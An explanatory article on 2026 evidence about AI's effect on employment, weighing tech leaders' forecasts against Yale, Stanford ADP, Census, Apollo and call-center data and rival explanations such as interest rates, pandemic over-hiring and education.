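Sam Altman of OpenAI said in May 2026 that he had been "pretty wrong" about AI's economic impact and had expected it to eliminate more entry-level office jobs by then. He added that it might still do so. According to *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei are both walking back their AI jobs* (Rogelberg, 2026), he changed his mind partly because he let AI answer his messages and then went back to answering them himself, since he cares about dealing with people. His personal experience is weak evidence about whether companies will keep paying junior analysts.

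Amodei's position has varied. In January 2026 he called AI a "general labor substitute for humans", but in May he said that if AI does 90 percent of a job, people will spend all their time on the remaining 10 percent and become about ten times as productive. That protects jobs only if demand grows too, and even then the gains may go to other people. Fortune (2026) pointed out that cheaper legal services could benefit a law firm's partners while first-year associates lose the document review they used to do.

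In June, Amodei argued that large, lasting job losses might be "an intrinsic property of the technology" and called for wage insurance and a universal basic income (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar*). The May headline about him "walking back" his forecast was therefore soon out of date. Suleyman said the same month that he expected AI to help office workers complete tasks, not replace their roles.

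These statements are poor evidence for or against the predicted job losses. Frightening forecasts advertise the companies' products, but by May 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave their leaders a reason to sound less alarming.

### The labor market as a whole

June's unemployment rate was 4.2 percent, a level the Federal Reserve associates with full employment, and there were about as many job openings as unemployed people, according to Lichtenberg. Reaching even the bottom of Amodei's range would take roughly 10 million more unemployed people in a workforce of about 170 million. The unemployment rate leaves out people who have given up looking for work, and it counts a law graduate who works in a coffee shop as employed.

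The Yale Budget Lab looked for subtler signs of disruption by tracking the mix of occupations across the country for the first 33 months after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Its researchers report in Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse* that the share of people in highly exposed jobs stayed steady. That share should have fallen if AI were replacing workers on a large scale. They also didn't find a growing number of people from exposed jobs among the unemployed. The occupational mix was changing slightly faster than it did after the arrival of computers or the internet, but the change had begun before ChatGPT.

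EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that an update on October 14, 2026 still found no connection between the lab's measures of AI use and employment or unemployment. The researchers compare their method to a detector that would pick up a house burning down but might miss a small fire on the stove. The unemployment measures classify people by their previous jobs, so they can't classify graduates who have never been hired.

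Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, reached a similar conclusion to Yale's in July 2026. He found that unemployment had not risen faster among people whose jobs contain many tasks that Claude automates. In a forecast quoted by Lichtenberg, he said he doesn't expect unemployment to be noticeably higher in a year, "at least not because of AI".

*1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports a less reassuring estimate, that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would if growth had continued at its 2005–2019 pace. The estimate comes from the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the job market, and RAISE US, a group that a former commerce secretary co-founded. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The two groups say the gap comes from employers hiring fewer people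 rather than laying workers off. But the old trend might not have continued even without AI, and the groups themselves name higher interest rates and pandemic over-hiring as possible causes.

### Fewer jobs for beginners

The most detailed evidence of harm comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), a Stanford study of monthly records from the payroll company ADP. The records cover between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. The researchers sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI and tracked employment in each group by age.

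Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI fell about 11 percent between November 2022 and June 2026, while employment in the other three groups grew about 10 percent. Employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the others (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). This gap was 15 percent in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

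Employers were hiring fewer young workers into exposed jobs, but young workers already in those jobs were not leaving or losing them at a higher rate than before. This resembles the start of the scenario that Axios laid out in 2025, in which companies first stop opening new jobs, then stop replacing people who leave, and then replace the staff they have. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people tend to hand whole tasks to Claude, while employment was flat or rising in those where people mostly work alongside it.

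Such losses hardly affect total employment. According to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard*, people aged 22 to 25 held 7.4 percent of the jobs in a similar ADP sample in November 2022. About 57 percent of them worked in the two most exposed groups, which is 42 of every 1,000 employees in the sample. By June 2026, those 42 jobs had fallen to about 37, but would have grown to 46 if they had kept pace. Total employment in the sample grew by about 60 for every 1,000 over the same period, so a shortfall of nine jobs for young workers is easy to miss.

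The same arithmetic raises a problem for Amodei's forecast. If half of those 42 jobs vanished and nobody who lost one found other work, unemployment would rise by only about two percentage points. It would reach 10 percent only if many experienced workers also lost their jobs, or if "entry-level" covered far more than people under 26.

Young people may also be finding other work. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) used a national survey and found no jump in recent graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026, either compared with earlier summers or relative to older graduates and young people without degrees. Including those who wanted a job but were not officially unemployed added nearly two percentage points to the rate, but this broader rate showed no significant rise either. This is compatible with the Stanford result, because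 a graduate who wanted to write software but became a home health aide is missing from one of Stanford's exposed occupations without being unemployed.

In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a study from the investment firm Apollo, Edlich and Slok (2026) found no detectable job losses but a 6.7 percent decline in real wage growth in highly exposed occupations after 2023. The decline was largest among low-paid service workers and insignificant among top earners, so it may have little to do with most professional jobs. The Stanford team found little difference in base pay between more and less exposed jobs.

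### AI, interest rates or over-hiring?

The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out. Higher rates make it more expensive to expand, so companies hire less. The labor economist Kathryn Anne Edwards told Platformer that in a weak job market employers can also demand more experience for the same job, since so many people are applying. Beginners then have more trouble getting hired, even if no software can do their work. She thinks the weak market would explain almost everything happening to young workers, and that AI explains some of it for some of them.

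Edwards's explanation works well for young workers in general but less well for the gap between exposed and less exposed occupations. The Stanford team tested several rival explanations by adjusting for differences between occupations. The table compares workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed fifth of occupations with those in the least exposed fifth.

| Adjusting for | Employment growth in the most exposed jobs, relative to the least exposed |
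|---|---|
| Nothing | −18 percentage points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 |
| Working from home | −15 |
| Share of workers with degrees | −9 |
| All three | −8 |

Interest rates seem to make no difference, but the measure of sensitivity to rates uses data from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods. It may miss how the 2022 rate increases affected offices.

Adjusting for education has a much larger effect, halving the gap. With all three adjustments, the result is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. Something other than AI may have hurt young graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. Or AI may be good at what people learn from textbooks, in which case adjusting for education removes part of AI's own effect. These explanations are hard to separate because graduates make up no more than 35 percent of the workforce in any occupation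 in the least exposed fifth. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the estimates with and without the education adjustment as a range.

Pandemic over-hiring explains part of the decline but probably not all of it. Employment of young people in the most exposed occupations rose 13 points relative to the least exposed by mid-2020, then fell 30 points. The first 13 points of the fall undid the boom, returning the two groups to roughly their 2018–2019 positions by late 2022. If over-hiring were the whole explanation, the decline should have stopped there. Excluding computer occupations also barely changes the results, and excluding technology firms shrinks them only slightly.

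A bigger worry is that the ADP figures may not describe the whole country. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed groups of young workers grew by about 13 points in the ADP data but by only 2 points in a large Census Bureau survey, too little to rule out no change. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) also reports that estimates accounting for each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to how the analysis is set up. AI is probably one reason companies are hiring fewer beginners for exposed jobs, but 19 percent is too high an estimate of its effect if education or ADP's mix of firms accounts for much of the gap.

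### Call centers

Call centers are a natural place to look for job losses, since chatbots do much of the same work. Torsten Slok of Apollo says call center employment has held steady or grown despite wider use of AI, according to Rogelberg. He argues that when each conversation costs less, companies serve more customers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, however, projects slower growth for customer support representatives through 2034, Lichtenberg reports.

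A steady total can hide losses among beginners here too. In the American payroll data, customer service employment has fallen among workers up to age 30 but grown among older ones, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab. If chatbots were simply replacing customer service workers, older ones should be losing jobs too.

### Why small effects so far may not last

AI has improved rapidly. Its score on software engineering tests rose from 4.4 percent in 2023 to 71.7 percent in 2024, according to Brynjolfsson and colleagues. They also cite a 2025 study in which AI systems matched or outperformed professionals nearly half the time on a set of economically valuable tasks.

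So the labor market has stayed calm because companies take time to reorganize around new software, not because the technology has disappointed. People also still have to check much of what it produces, as the studies of programmers found. McCrory adds that Claude does not yet handle all the tasks of any occupation. That protects workers only while it remains true, and the Stanford payroll data end in June 2026, so they cannot reflect models released since then.

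The Yale researchers noted in Brookings that about half of Claude chatbot use was to help people with their work, whereas when businesses built Claude into their own software, 77 percent of its tasks were automation. They think the larger risk to jobs comes from companies redesigning whole processes around this kind of automation.

Martha Gimbel, the Yale lab's director, expects a recession to be the next big test. She told Rogelberg that British mill owners rushed to buy power looms and other labor-saving machines when the Napoleonic Wars restricted trade. A company with falling sales today would have a similar reason to try running an office with fewer people, and it would have much better software for this than when Amodei made his forecast.
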